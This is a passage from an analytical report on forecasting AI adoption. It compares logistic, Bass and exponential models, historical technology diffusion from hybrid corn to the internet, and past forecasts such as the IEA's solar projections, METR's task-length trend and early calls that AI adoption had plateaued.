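The 2001 review recommends short-term forecasts as a test of whether a model is appropriate. For AI in American firms, that test will take time, because S-curves drawn through the two Census points with ceilings of 40% and 100% differ by only four percentage points in October 2027, at 31% and 35%. The bureau has also reworded its question since the second point, so it may be hard to tell a gap of that size from the effect of the new wording.

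### A short series from the workplace

Alpay and Alpay provide an example of model choice on a short series about AI itself. They describe 18 months of weekly active users of an AI document-analysis tool offered to 1,200 office workers at an unnamed Fortune 500 company. Usage fell after the launch and later recovered. They compared the logistic and Bass models with a logistic curve that has a temporary bump and with a two-component model of their own:

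A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

N₀ is the initial use driven by novelty, which fades at rate α, and U is the ceiling of lasting use, which the tool approaches at rate β. The models are compared by the Akaike information criterion, which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The two-component model scored 156, the logistic with a bump 169, the logistic 199 and Bass 201. The estimated ceiling was 33.2, with a standard error of only 1.2.

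The dip almost guarantees this ranking because logistic and Bass curves can never fall. A large enough dip counts against them whatever happens to adoption later. The score measures fit within the 78 weeks and does not test the ceiling. The narrow error on the ceiling also depends on the assumption that a single process generated the whole series, but the company changed the tool twice, first building it into existing workflows and then letting it carry out tasks automatically.

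The evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. Alpay and Alpay publish none of the company's data, so others cannot refit the models to its 40 observations. The paper also reports a low point at week 18, but its own formula and published parameters put it at about week 5.

The data that readers can check are synthetic, as Alpay and Alpay state. They are 21 daily values written into the paper's code, and the paper's small head-to-head trial of chatbots and agents is also simulated. The 21 values rise, dip and rise again. A two-component curve cannot follow that path because it can turn only once, yet the paper's statistical test did not clearly separate it from the logistic with a bump (p = 0.11). The example shows how easily a short series yields a precise-looking ceiling, but it is not evidence of where workplace AI use will level off.

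### Remedies and what each assumes

The most direct remedy is to set the ceiling from outside knowledge, such as a count of the households or firms that could ever use the product. The forecaster then has to estimate only the speed and timing of growth, which early data show much better. This assumes that the forecaster knows who will eventually want the product, and for AI that is the disputed question. The ceiling can also change with outside variables, as in a forecast of British business telephones that Meade presents, but the forecaster then has to predict those variables too.

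A second remedy is to borrow p and q from similar products with complete records. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* lists unclear rules for choosing those products as a recurring problem, besides the bias towards products that succeeded. Forecasters can also borrow across countries. Meade describes models that pool the early growth of digital mobile phones in several European countries in the 1990s, and others that use a country's record with one technology, such as fax, to forecast when that country will adopt another. These models assume that the countries or technologies are similar enough for one record to stand in for another.

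Bayesian methods make borrowing more flexible. Before looking at the data, the forecaster sets a probability distribution for each parameter, called a prior, and the data then shift and narrow it. *Predicting future insurance markets* (Maier and Scherer, 2026) does this for privately owned electric cars in Germany. Its priors come from earlier products and centre on a p of about 0.003 and a q of about 0.25. It updates these priors with quarterly counts from July 2020, when there were 89,019 such cars, to January 2026. It leaves out earlier years because growth changed pace abruptly in 2020, around the time the government raised its purchase subsidy.

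Maier and Scherer tried to estimate the ceiling in the same way, but the procedure performed poorly, probably because the data covered too little of the curve. They therefore fixed the ceiling at 41 million cars, assuming that most private cars will eventually be electric. The priors for p and q mattered less as data came in, and two different sets of priors gave similar forecasts once the model had used all the observations. Changing the ceiling also made little difference to the forecasts up to 2040. That is reassuring for an insurer planning to 2040, but it also means that the observations so far fit very different ceilings about equally well. The assumed ceiling does matter by around 2056, when the model forecasts that new adoption will peak.

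Maier and Scherer also tested an older approach that estimates p and q by least squares and adds random fluctuations around the resulting curve. Its 95% intervals were far too narrow and moved drastically when the data were extended, because the approach treated the estimated p and q as exact. The Bayesian intervals began very wide and narrowed as evidence accumulated, but they still left out uncertainty about the ceiling, which the method had fixed.

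Wagenvoort offers a correction for the downward bias in fitted ceilings. The forecaster fits a logistic curve, simulates many new series with the estimated growth rate and noise, and measures what fraction of the true ceiling the fits recover at the same stage of the curve. Dividing the original estimate by that fraction gives the corrected one. In simulations with data up to 5% of the ceiling, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4 times the true ceiling to about the true value, and half of the corrected estimates lay between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true ceiling. With the correction, electric cars are projected to make up about 70% of new car sales worldwide by 2030, up from about 20% in 2024. The correction requires growth to follow a logistic curve with little noise. The car series has 15 observations and about four times as much noise as the main simulations, so Wagenvoort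 presents the projection as an illustration of the method.

The remaining remedy is to publish a range of curves. Wagenvoort and colleagues built one from 120 past growth histories. Their median forecast for the world's solar power in 2050 is roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 470, a 36-fold difference. They used only histories that cover a complete S-curve, so the forecast assumes that solar power will complete one too.

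A simple version of the argument uses only the logistic formula. Every curve in this table passes through the Census shares for November 2025 and October 2026.

| Assumed ceiling | Starting growth rate needed, per year | October 2027 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 31% | 39% |
| 60% | 0.61 | 34% | 53% |
| 80% | 0.54 | 35% | 63% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 35% | 71% |
| None (exponential) | 0.40 | 37% | above 120% |

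The S-curves differ by four points after one year and by 32 points after four years. This range depends on which ceilings the forecaster chose to include. Readers may assume the middle rows are the most likely, although the two data points provide no evidence for this.

### The exponential's missing ceiling

Exponential extrapolation, in the last row, estimates no ceiling and assumes that none will matter within the forecast period. This is an advantage in short-term forecasts, because the growth rate is the quantity that early data measure best, and the model has no other parameter that noise could distort.

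If the true curve is logistic, an exponential that starts near zero and keeps growing at the rate q overestimates adoption by a factor of 1/(1 − F), where F is the share of the ceiling actually reached. The forecast is 11% too high when adoption reaches a tenth of the ceiling, a third too high at a quarter of it, and double the true value at half. It stays within 10% of the true value only if the ceiling is at least eleven times the level that adoption reaches. That is impossible once adoption exceeds about 9%, because the ceiling on a share cannot be above 100%.

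Forecasters can delay the error by using the latest growth rate instead of the earliest. For the technology that 5% of firms use, continued growth at today's rate of 0.475 gives 21% adoption after three years, close to the 17.6% and 19.1% from the S-curves with 50% and 100% ceilings. After five years it gives 54%, against 30% and 39%. The early data cannot rule out the exponential or show which ceiling is right. Forecasters need outside knowledge to justify how far ahead they extend an exponential, just as they need it to justify the ceiling of an S-curve.

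Forecasters have less outside knowledge about where growth will stop for quantities without a known limit, such as token use. If volume doubles every year, a ceiling at ten times today's volume leaves room for about three more doublings, and a ceiling at ten thousand times leaves room for about thirteen.

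## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread

Forecasters usually draw the outside knowledge that an S-curve needs from older technologies, because their adoption curves are complete and AI's is not. Economists began to study such curves closely in the 1950s, and later work followed the pattern of a study of how hybrid corn spread.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which seed companies make by crossing inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, and American farmers began to buy it in the early 1930s. Farmers in Iowa planted 6% of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90% in 1940, while farmers in Georgia planted very little until the late 1940s. In his University of Chicago dissertation, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) tried to explain such differences.

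Zvi Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the yearly share of corn acreage under hybrids in each of 31 states and 132 districts within them. He found the ceilings by eye, plotting the data on logistic graph paper and trying different values until the points formed a straight line. He then calculated the slope of the log-odds from the years in which an area was between 5% and 95% of its ceiling. The curves fitted closely, so a start date, a slope and a ceiling could describe each area. The table gives all three for six states, along with the time each slope implies for the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

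| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | Slope per year | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Ohio | 1937 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Griliches attributed the start dates to supply. Hybrid corn was, in his words, "an invention of a method of inventing". A hybrid suited to Iowa did not suit places with a different growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones region by region. Seed companies went first to areas where corn covered much of the land and where they could adapt a neighbouring area's hybrids. Southern farmers started late because good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Even then, they switched more slowly than farmers in Iowa and neighbouring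 states.

The slopes and ceilings of hybrid corn's adoption curves depended on what farmers stood to gain. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, points out that hybrid seed raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so it added the most bushels on land that already yielded well, and that farmers with more acres of corn gained more by switching. Yield and corn acreage per farm explain a good part of the variation in both slopes and ceilings. In the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were low and erratic, hybrid seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land, and its share levelled off at 30 to 60%.

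The gap between states changed as expected if each state followed an S-curve with its own start date and ceiling. On Griliches's curves, hybrids covered nearly all of Iowa's corn acreage in 1944 and about 1% of Georgia's. By 1957 the gap had shrunk from 99 percentage points to 27, and it could not fall below 20 unless Georgia's ceiling rose.

Regional differences also make national curves misleading because, as Griliches noted, a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic. In a country made up equally of Iowa and Georgia, hybrid corn's share would have risen only from 50% in 1942 to 52% in 1946, and a forecaster could reasonably have taken about 50% as the ceiling. The share would then have climbed to 90% as Georgia adopted hybrids.

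Even the regional ceilings on hybrid corn adoption proved unreliable. In his dissertation, Griliches put them at 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi and South Carolina. Three years later he expected the South to settle at 70 to 80%, and warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn could move a ceiling again. Much later, he described time in his logistic curve as essentially exogenous, meaning that adoption in the model rises as time passes and does not respond to events along the way.

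### Twelve industrial innovations

The economist Edwin Mansfield published a similar study of industry in 1961. It covered twelve innovations among large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads, and all but one required heavy new equipment. Stokey (2020) reports in *Technology Diffusion* that the time until half the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Every innovation eventually reached all the firms, so Mansfield concentrated on the speed of adoption rather than its ceiling.

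He fitted a logistic curve to the spread of each innovation and related the slopes to profitability and cost. He measured profitability by dividing the payback period that firms in the industry required of an investment by the innovation's actual payback period, so a ratio of 2 meant that the innovation paid for itself twice as fast as firms required. Raising the ratio by one point added 0.53 a year to the slope, which is enough to raise the slope for hybrid corn in Georgia to that in Iowa. A larger investment relative to the firm's assets reduced the slope.

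The fit had a correlation of 0.997, but Mansfield was explaining twelve slopes with six coefficients, one for each of the four industries, one for profitability and one for cost. The tin can in brewing was an outlier that affected the estimates, although profitability and cost kept their expected effects without it. Mansfield also tested four other explanations, including industry growth and the phase of the business cycle, and none was statistically significant.

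After a firm first adopted a technology, switching over fully could take years. Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* describes a later study of 30 railroads that were replacing steam locomotives with diesel. More than 70% took over eight years to complete the switch, and 10% took over fourteen. Iowa's farmers had been similarly cautious, and almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. Mansfield's later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that large firms tend to start earlier than small ones, and that late starters tend to switch faster once they begin. That pattern favours forecasts in which the gaps between early and late adopters close.

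### Motors, telephones, computers and the internet

Electricity spread much more slowly than hybrid corn. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. These figures come from a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David, who had earlier derived an S-curve from differences between firms. David wanted to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little, and he argued that factories had seen the same delay in productivity gains with electric motors.

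A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which drove every machine in the building through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, production was stacked on many floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at one speed. Owners who replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the belts gained almost nothing. The gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, which Buteau, in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, calls the real breakthrough. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so architects could design light single-storey buildings and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. David dated the jump in manufacturing productivity to the early 1920s, some forty years after the first generating stations. By then, motors supplied a little over half of the power that drove factory machines.

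An adoption curve for electric motors would count both a factory with one big motor and a factory rebuilt around small ones as adopters, although only the second gained much from the change. Part of the delay in rebuilding was financial, because a firm with a sound building and a working engine had little reason to scrap them early.

Adoption can depend heavily on conditions outside the technology, as it did with tractors. Stokey summarises work by Manuelli and Seshadri on American farms, where tractors went on sale in 1910 and spread between 1920 and 1960. Quality-adjusted tractor prices fell fastest before 1920, but few farmers bought tractors then. Tractors spread quickly once farm wages began to rise sharply in the mid-1930s, because higher wages made labour-saving machines more profitable. A forecaster who extrapolated from the falling price alone would have expected the boom about fifteen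 years too early.

Electricity took about four decades to go from zero to 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six, according to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. The personal computer spread faster. Census Bureau surveys found that 8% of American households had one in 1984, 23% in 1993 and 51% in 2000. The log-odds of ownership rose by 0.13 a year between 1984 and 1993 and by 0.18 a year between 1993 and 2000. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, fitted to the 1984 and 1993 figures, would therefore have forecast only 43% for 2000. Young proved that contagion at constant rates cannot make the log-odds rise faster over time. Falling prices and the arrival of the web probably explain the acceleration.

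The internet went from 18% of American homes in 1997 to 42% in 2000, according to the same surveys. It reached people through computers and telephone lines they already had. By 2000, about four in five homes with a computer were online, so computer ownership was temporarily limiting the internet's spread.

### The record across countries

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn built the main historical database on how technologies spread between countries. It follows 104 technologies in 166 countries over 200 years, according to *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*. An early analysis by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, used about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that countries differed about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in their income per head. The same countries tended to lead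 or lag across technologies. Gaps in use closed by about 4% a year on average, enough to halve a gap in 17 years. They closed three times as fast for technologies developed after 1925 as for earlier ones.

The analysis also found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use. Historical records often measure quantities with no natural limit, such as the electricity a country generates or the tonnage of its ships. Suppose the share of households with electricity follows a logistic curve with q at 0.5, and each connected household uses 5% more every year. Ten years after the inflection point, 99% of households have electricity and adoption has nearly stopped. Total use is still growing by more than 5% a year, so a logistic curve fitted to it would need a higher ceiling each time the data were extended.

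Griliches measured the spread of hybrid corn as a share of acreage, which rises both when more farmers try hybrids and when each one plants more of them. His data therefore included intensity of use, and logistic curves fitted them very well because no farmer could plant more than all of his corn with hybrid seed. The logistic fails for measures without an upper limit, which for AI are tokens and spending.

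Exponential forecasts of volumes can fail too. Metcalfe recalls that, between the world wars, the American economists Simon Kuznets and Arthur Burns compared the output of many industries and found that growth rates usually declined as industries aged. Both thought this happened mainly because the technical improvements that followed an industry's founding invention mattered less and less. The economy as a whole did not have to slow, because new industries kept taking the lead. By that reasoning, an exponential forecast of token use depends on new uses of AI arriving as fast as older ones mature.

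According to *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, different countries' adoption curves for a given technology look like the same curve shifted sideways and up or down. A sideways shift means that a country started later, and a downward shift means that it uses less of the technology for its size, even long after it started. Comin and Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

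Comin and the economist Martí Mestieri measured how long 25 technologies took to reach about 130 countries and how much each country used them. Delays shrank over two centuries, most of all in poor countries, so newer technologies reach those countries sooner. Over the same period, rich and poor countries grew further apart in how much they use a technology once they have it. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, find that differences in adoption delays explain a significant part of the divergence in incomes between countries in the nineteenth century, and that differences in intensity of use explain the divergence in the twentieth.

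Suppose a poor country gets a technology ten years after a rich one and eventually uses a third as much of it per person. A survey of whether people use the technology at all would show the gap closing within a few decades, even though the rich country still used three times as much per person. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which covers 15 technologies and 166 countries, estimates that differences in how much people use technologies account for about 40% of the variation in income per head. That figure comes from a model in which technology adoption drives growth, but higher incomes also let people afford more technology.

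### Language models on a Gompertz curve

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with older technologies by fitting Gompertz curves to language models, mobile phones, fixed broadband, electric cars and personal computers. The older technologies followed the usual S-shape. Language models had no slow start between 2020 and 2024, and the paper calls their early acceleration "hyper-growth".

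The comparison is weak evidence about the speed of AI adoption because it uses different measures for the older technologies and for language models. The data for the older technologies count things like subscriptions and ownership. For language models, Occhini and colleagues counted the speakers of every language that at least one openly available conversational model covers. When a company releases a model that handles Hindi, all Hindi speakers count as reached, whether or not any of them uses it. Developers also tend to cover the largest languages early, so this way of counting almost automatically produces a steep rise followed by an early slowdown.

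The time scale makes the growth rates even harder to compare. Occhini and colleagues measured time in standard deviations of each technology's own observation period. That is about 1.4 years for five yearly observations and 8.7 years for thirty, so two technologies with the same fitted growth constant could differ sixfold in actual speed. The constant of 1.31 for language models describes the shape of the curve within its observation period but does not by itself give the speed of adoption in years.

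The paper is more informative about what Griliches called availability. Developers have to build AI for each language, much as breeders had to develop corn hybrids for each region, and have done so very unevenly. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Occhini and colleagues attribute Europe's advantage to the European Union's support for minority languages. Public effort had a similar effect on corn. State breeding stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin did more research than expected for their corn acreage, and hybrids spread faster to the north than to the south.

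### ChatGPT against the historical trend

Epoch AI estimated how quickly a product launched in 2022 would have spread if it had followed the trend among American household technologies. It used a well-known chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig, which covers technologies from electricity to the internet, and recorded how many years each took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households. These times have become shorter, with the fitted line for 70% falling from about 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to about 17 years for one introduced in 2000.

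Extended to 2022, the trends predict 10% adoption after about 8 years, 30% after 10.5, 50% after 12 and 70% after 13. ChatGPT had weekly users equal to 10% of the American population in just under two years and 30% about six months later, so it reached both marks about four times as fast as the trends predict. Its lead does not come only from a quick start, since the trends predict two and a half years between 10% and 30%.

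Epoch AI had no direct count of American users, so it multiplied ChatGPT's reported weekly users worldwide by the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website. This assumes that Americans visit about as often as other users. A stricter measure, daily use, gave 7.4% of Americans in March 2025, still well ahead of a trend that predicted 10% in late 2030. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did.

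The prediction is itself an extrapolation, with the usual problems. Epoch AI found that the time technologies take to reach higher levels of adoption has been falling faster than the time they take to reach lower ones. If these trends continued, the fitted lines would eventually cross, and a technology would reach 70% of households before it reached 10%. The trend can therefore only be a rough guide, but its imprecision can't explain a fourfold difference.

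### Choosing what to compare AI with

ChatGPT may have spread quickly mainly because the infrastructure it needed was already in place. Power and telephone companies had to run wires to every street before households could use their services, whereas ChatGPT needed only a web browser, which most Americans already had on a phone or computer. It reached 100 million users worldwide in about two months. Epoch AI looked for products that had grown faster, and the most plausible candidates it found were the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads. Both also ran on phones that people already owned, and Threads let them sign up with an existing Instagram account. Apps are therefore a closer comparison than electricity or the telephone for the first few years of consumer AI, and ChatGPT's lead over other apps is much smaller.

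Most items on the household chart were purchases, while about 95% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 paid nothing. If the same proportion held in the United States, only about 1.5% of the population was paying for ChatGPT when weekly users reached 30%, so adoption measured by purchases had barely begun.

The difference between households and individuals probably biases the comparison the other way. A household counts as having a telephone if anyone in it does, so if 30% of individuals used ChatGPT, more than 30% of households could easily have contained a user. Counting households would then have made ChatGPT's spread look faster. But one person's chatbot account may not serve everyone in the home, as a telephone or an electric light did.

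The launch date is debatable, because language models existed long before ChatGPT. Epoch AI considered counting from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. That adds a little over two years and leaves AI well ahead of the trend. Counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design that current models use, adds about five and a half years. By that count, AI took roughly 7.5 years to reach 10% and 8 years to reach 30%, against predictions of 8 and 10.5 years, and most of its apparent lead disappears. Epoch AI rejects dates before about 2020 because earlier language models were much less useful. That is a fair argument about consumer adoption, but historians date electricity's slow spread from its first generating stations, when electricity was also far less useful than it later became.

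Lists of household technologies also leave out the failures. Epoch AI included only technologies that reached all four levels of adoption, and acknowledges that this creates a selection bias. The trend therefore describes how quickly successful products reached 70%, not how likely a product at 30% is to get there. The rule probably also exaggerates the acceleration. The chart's data end in 2005, so a product launched in 1950 had 55 years to reach 70%, while one launched in 1990 had only 15. Even the internet was excluded because it had not reached 70% by then. If the true trend is slower, ChatGPT is further ahead of it, and Epoch AI judges that the bias does not substantially change its conclusions.

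Mansfield's innovations are a better guide to adoption by firms than any of the household technologies. The large firms he studied took 7.8 years on average to reach 50% adoption. The Census surveys put AI use among American firms with 250 or more employees at 40.7% up to October 2026, just under four years after ChatGPT's launch. If the log-odds of use among these firms rise by 0.50 a year, the slope for all American firms assuming a ceiling of 100%, half of them will be using AI by mid-2027, 4.6 years after the launch. That is faster than Mansfield's average and well within his range of 0.9 to 15 years. But Mansfield's adopters had bought coke ovens and mining machines, while a firm can answer yes to the Census question after trying a chatbot in one department. AI will probably take years longer to replace firms' older methods, as diesel replaced steam on the railroads.

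## How past extrapolations and plateau forecasts turned out

A forecast published before the outcome is known is a stricter test of a method than a curve fitted afterwards. Such forecasts exist for solar power, internet traffic, AI capabilities and, since 2025, AI adoption. Some predicted a plateau too early, and others extrapolated growth that then slowed.

### Solar power forecasts that kept levelling off

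The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The editions of 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015. The world added 50 gigawatts, ten times the highest projection, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit.

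The IEA kept underestimating solar growth because it kept using the same shape of forecast. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, its main scenario held yearly installations constant at about their current level. Each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest data, then drew another flat line. An S-curve has constant yearly additions at its inflection point, so each edition in effect put the inflection point in its year of publication. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* reported that the 2018 edition was more pessimistic, with yearly additions falling steadily until 2035.

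The IEA's defence is that these scenarios are not forecasts and only show where existing policies would lead. But the forecasts in its shorter-term market reports had the same fault. After a record 153 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 2015, the agency forecast 148 for 2016, 134 for 2017 and 131 for 2018. Carbon Brief pointed out that earlier reports had also forecast an end to the rise, while actual additions kept climbing. New policies do explain some of the error, and the IEA cited a wave of them when it raised its renewables forecast in December 2022. Gabbatiss (2022) calculated in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* that the new forecast had 76% more growth than the one from two years earlier.

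A study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of renewables, especially solar, were far too low. Total demand changes slowly, so a cautious forecast of it cannot be far off. For a quantity that grows by tens of per cent a year, the same caution produces a large error within five years.

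Forecasters have also predicted plateaus too early for falling quantities. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the United Nations' projections for countries with declining birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to flatten out, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. Birth rates must stop falling eventually, and Alexander thinks South Korea's may recently have done so.

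### A sigmoid fitted to AI task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR found that this length had grown exponentially since 2019.

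Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania disputed this in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed. A symmetric S-curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so the ceiling would be less than twice the current level. The longest time horizon METR had measured at the start of the year was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, so the fitted curve implied that time horizons would never get much beyond ten hours.

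OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper appeared, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) judged that the results had debunked it "in real time". METR estimated the time horizon of one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide for that estimate alone to settle the matter. Stronger evidence came in METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

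The Pennsylvania researchers also proposed a model in which capability is the product of base abilities and reasoning abilities, each with its own S-curve. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November results show no such levelling off. The researchers had said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that a few years of data fit both an exponential and a curve that levels off, but their preferred curve depended on the same data, and its forecast was the one that failed.

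An exponential forecast of the same measure also seemed wrong at first, because it looked too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a prediction she published on January 14. Task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because growth seemed to have quickened, and gave an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although the new tasks make the comparison loose.

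Such comparisons are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. The growth rate is therefore certain enough to judge the sigmoid forecast, but the data cannot show whether 24 or 40 hours was the better forecast for the year. The doubling time might also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

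METR's figures measure capability and do not directly measure adoption. Models could double their task length every few months while the share of firms using them barely moved. The time horizon is also a limited measure of capability. According to a January 2026 note for METR (2026), it is the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long an AI can work alone. The tasks also mostly have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

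### Plateau calls about AI adoption

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of AI use by American firms with more than 250 employees, drawn from the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey. The rate had fallen from a peak of 14% to 12% (Fortune, 2025). Torsten Sløk, Apollo's chief economist, wrote that the data were "starting to show a slowdown". ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called the decline small and perhaps temporary.

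The Economist similarly concluded in November 2025 that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy", after estimating that the employment-weighted share of Americans using it at work had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%.

Nobody can check either forecast against the series it relied on, because that series ended. Until mid-November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". On November 17, three days before the release that The Economist analysed, it began asking about use in any business function, including marketing, accounting and other office work, so more firms answer yes. Willison, who redrew Apollo's chart in November 2026, left a gap in the line where the wording changed. The rate for large firms was about 12% before the change and about 30% by February 2026, and most of that jump probably comes from the new wording.

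Growth measured under the new wording is a fairer test. AI use among large firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, and it rose in every other size group too. Use in producing goods and services, narrowly defined, may have stayed flat while use in offices grew. But anyone who took the two calls to mean that firms were losing interest in AI was proved wrong within months.

Ramp, a corporate card provider, made the third call using data on its customers' payments. In December 2025, its *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that 45% of businesses had paid for AI in November, the same as in October. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, did not declare the boom over, writing, "I'm not calling it yet." He expected another rise only if the models improved or if firms learned from early adopters how to use them, and he thought both were likely. He also noted that adoption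 was still growing in retail, construction and manufacturing, where it had been low.

Growth then resumed. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) put the share at 56.8% in October 2026, up nearly 12 points in eleven months. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Ramp changed its method in June 2026. Even so, when the average gain is about one point a month, a single flat month is unremarkable. The FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) later described adoption in Ramp's data as having "risen steadily" since ChatGPT's launch and did not mention the pause.

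Apollo and The Economist both took a drop of two points or less, over a few months at most, as a sign that a roughly three-year-old trend was weakening. Kharazian did not interpret a flat month that way, and he also said what would restart growth. His account has proved the most accurate.

### Epoch AI's S-curve for Ramp's businesses

In mid-2025, when the share of businesses paying for AI in Ramp's data was approaching 40%, Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to the series that implied about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI called the fit naive. It did not publish values for the years in between, so scoring the forecast requires some assumptions.

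If the share followed a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling from 40% in mid-2025, its log-odds would have to rise by 0.72 a year to reach 80% by the start of 2028, which implies a share of about 63% in October 2026. Reaching 80% by the end of 2028 would take a rise of 0.51 a year and implies about 56%. The actual share was 56.8%, so the forecast is about six points too high if "by 2028" means the start of that year and almost exact if it means the end. Since November 2025 the log-odds have risen by 0.52 a year, and at that pace the share would reach 80% around the end of 2028.

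The same series allows a limited comparison of the two methods. In December 2025, a forecaster could have taken the growth from about 40% in mid-2025 to 45% in November and extended it to October 2026. Constant percentage growth gives about 60%, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives about 57%, and a flat line gives 45%. The logistic curve was the most accurate, but its three-point difference from constant percentage growth means little because the starting figure is rounded and Ramp changed its method along the way. The flat line's 12-point error is too large to be explained by rounding and the method change.

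### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

The best-documented failure of exponential extrapolation concerns internet traffic. In the late 1990s, executives, officials and journalists repeated the claim that it was doubling every three or four months. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In 2000, James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that at such a rate the country could not lay enough optical fibre to meet demand.

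Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, checked the claim against the available records. He found in *Internet growth* that traffic on the American backbone, the network's main long-distance links, had roughly doubled each year since early 1997, counting anything between 70% and 150% annual growth as a doubling. Traffic had grown about as fast as claimed for a short time in 1995 and 1996. His later estimates, in *Bytes and bits*, put monthly traffic at 16.3 terabytes in December 1994 and 1,500 in December 1996, a doubling every 112 days. People kept quoting the claimed rate for years after growth had slowed.

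The table uses the estimates to measure the error of two exponential forecasts that start from the 1,500 terabytes of December 1996.

| December | Doubling every 100 days (terabytes a month) | Doubling every year | Odlyzko's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 19,000 | 3,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 240,000 | 6,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 3 million | 12,000 | 10,000–16,000 |
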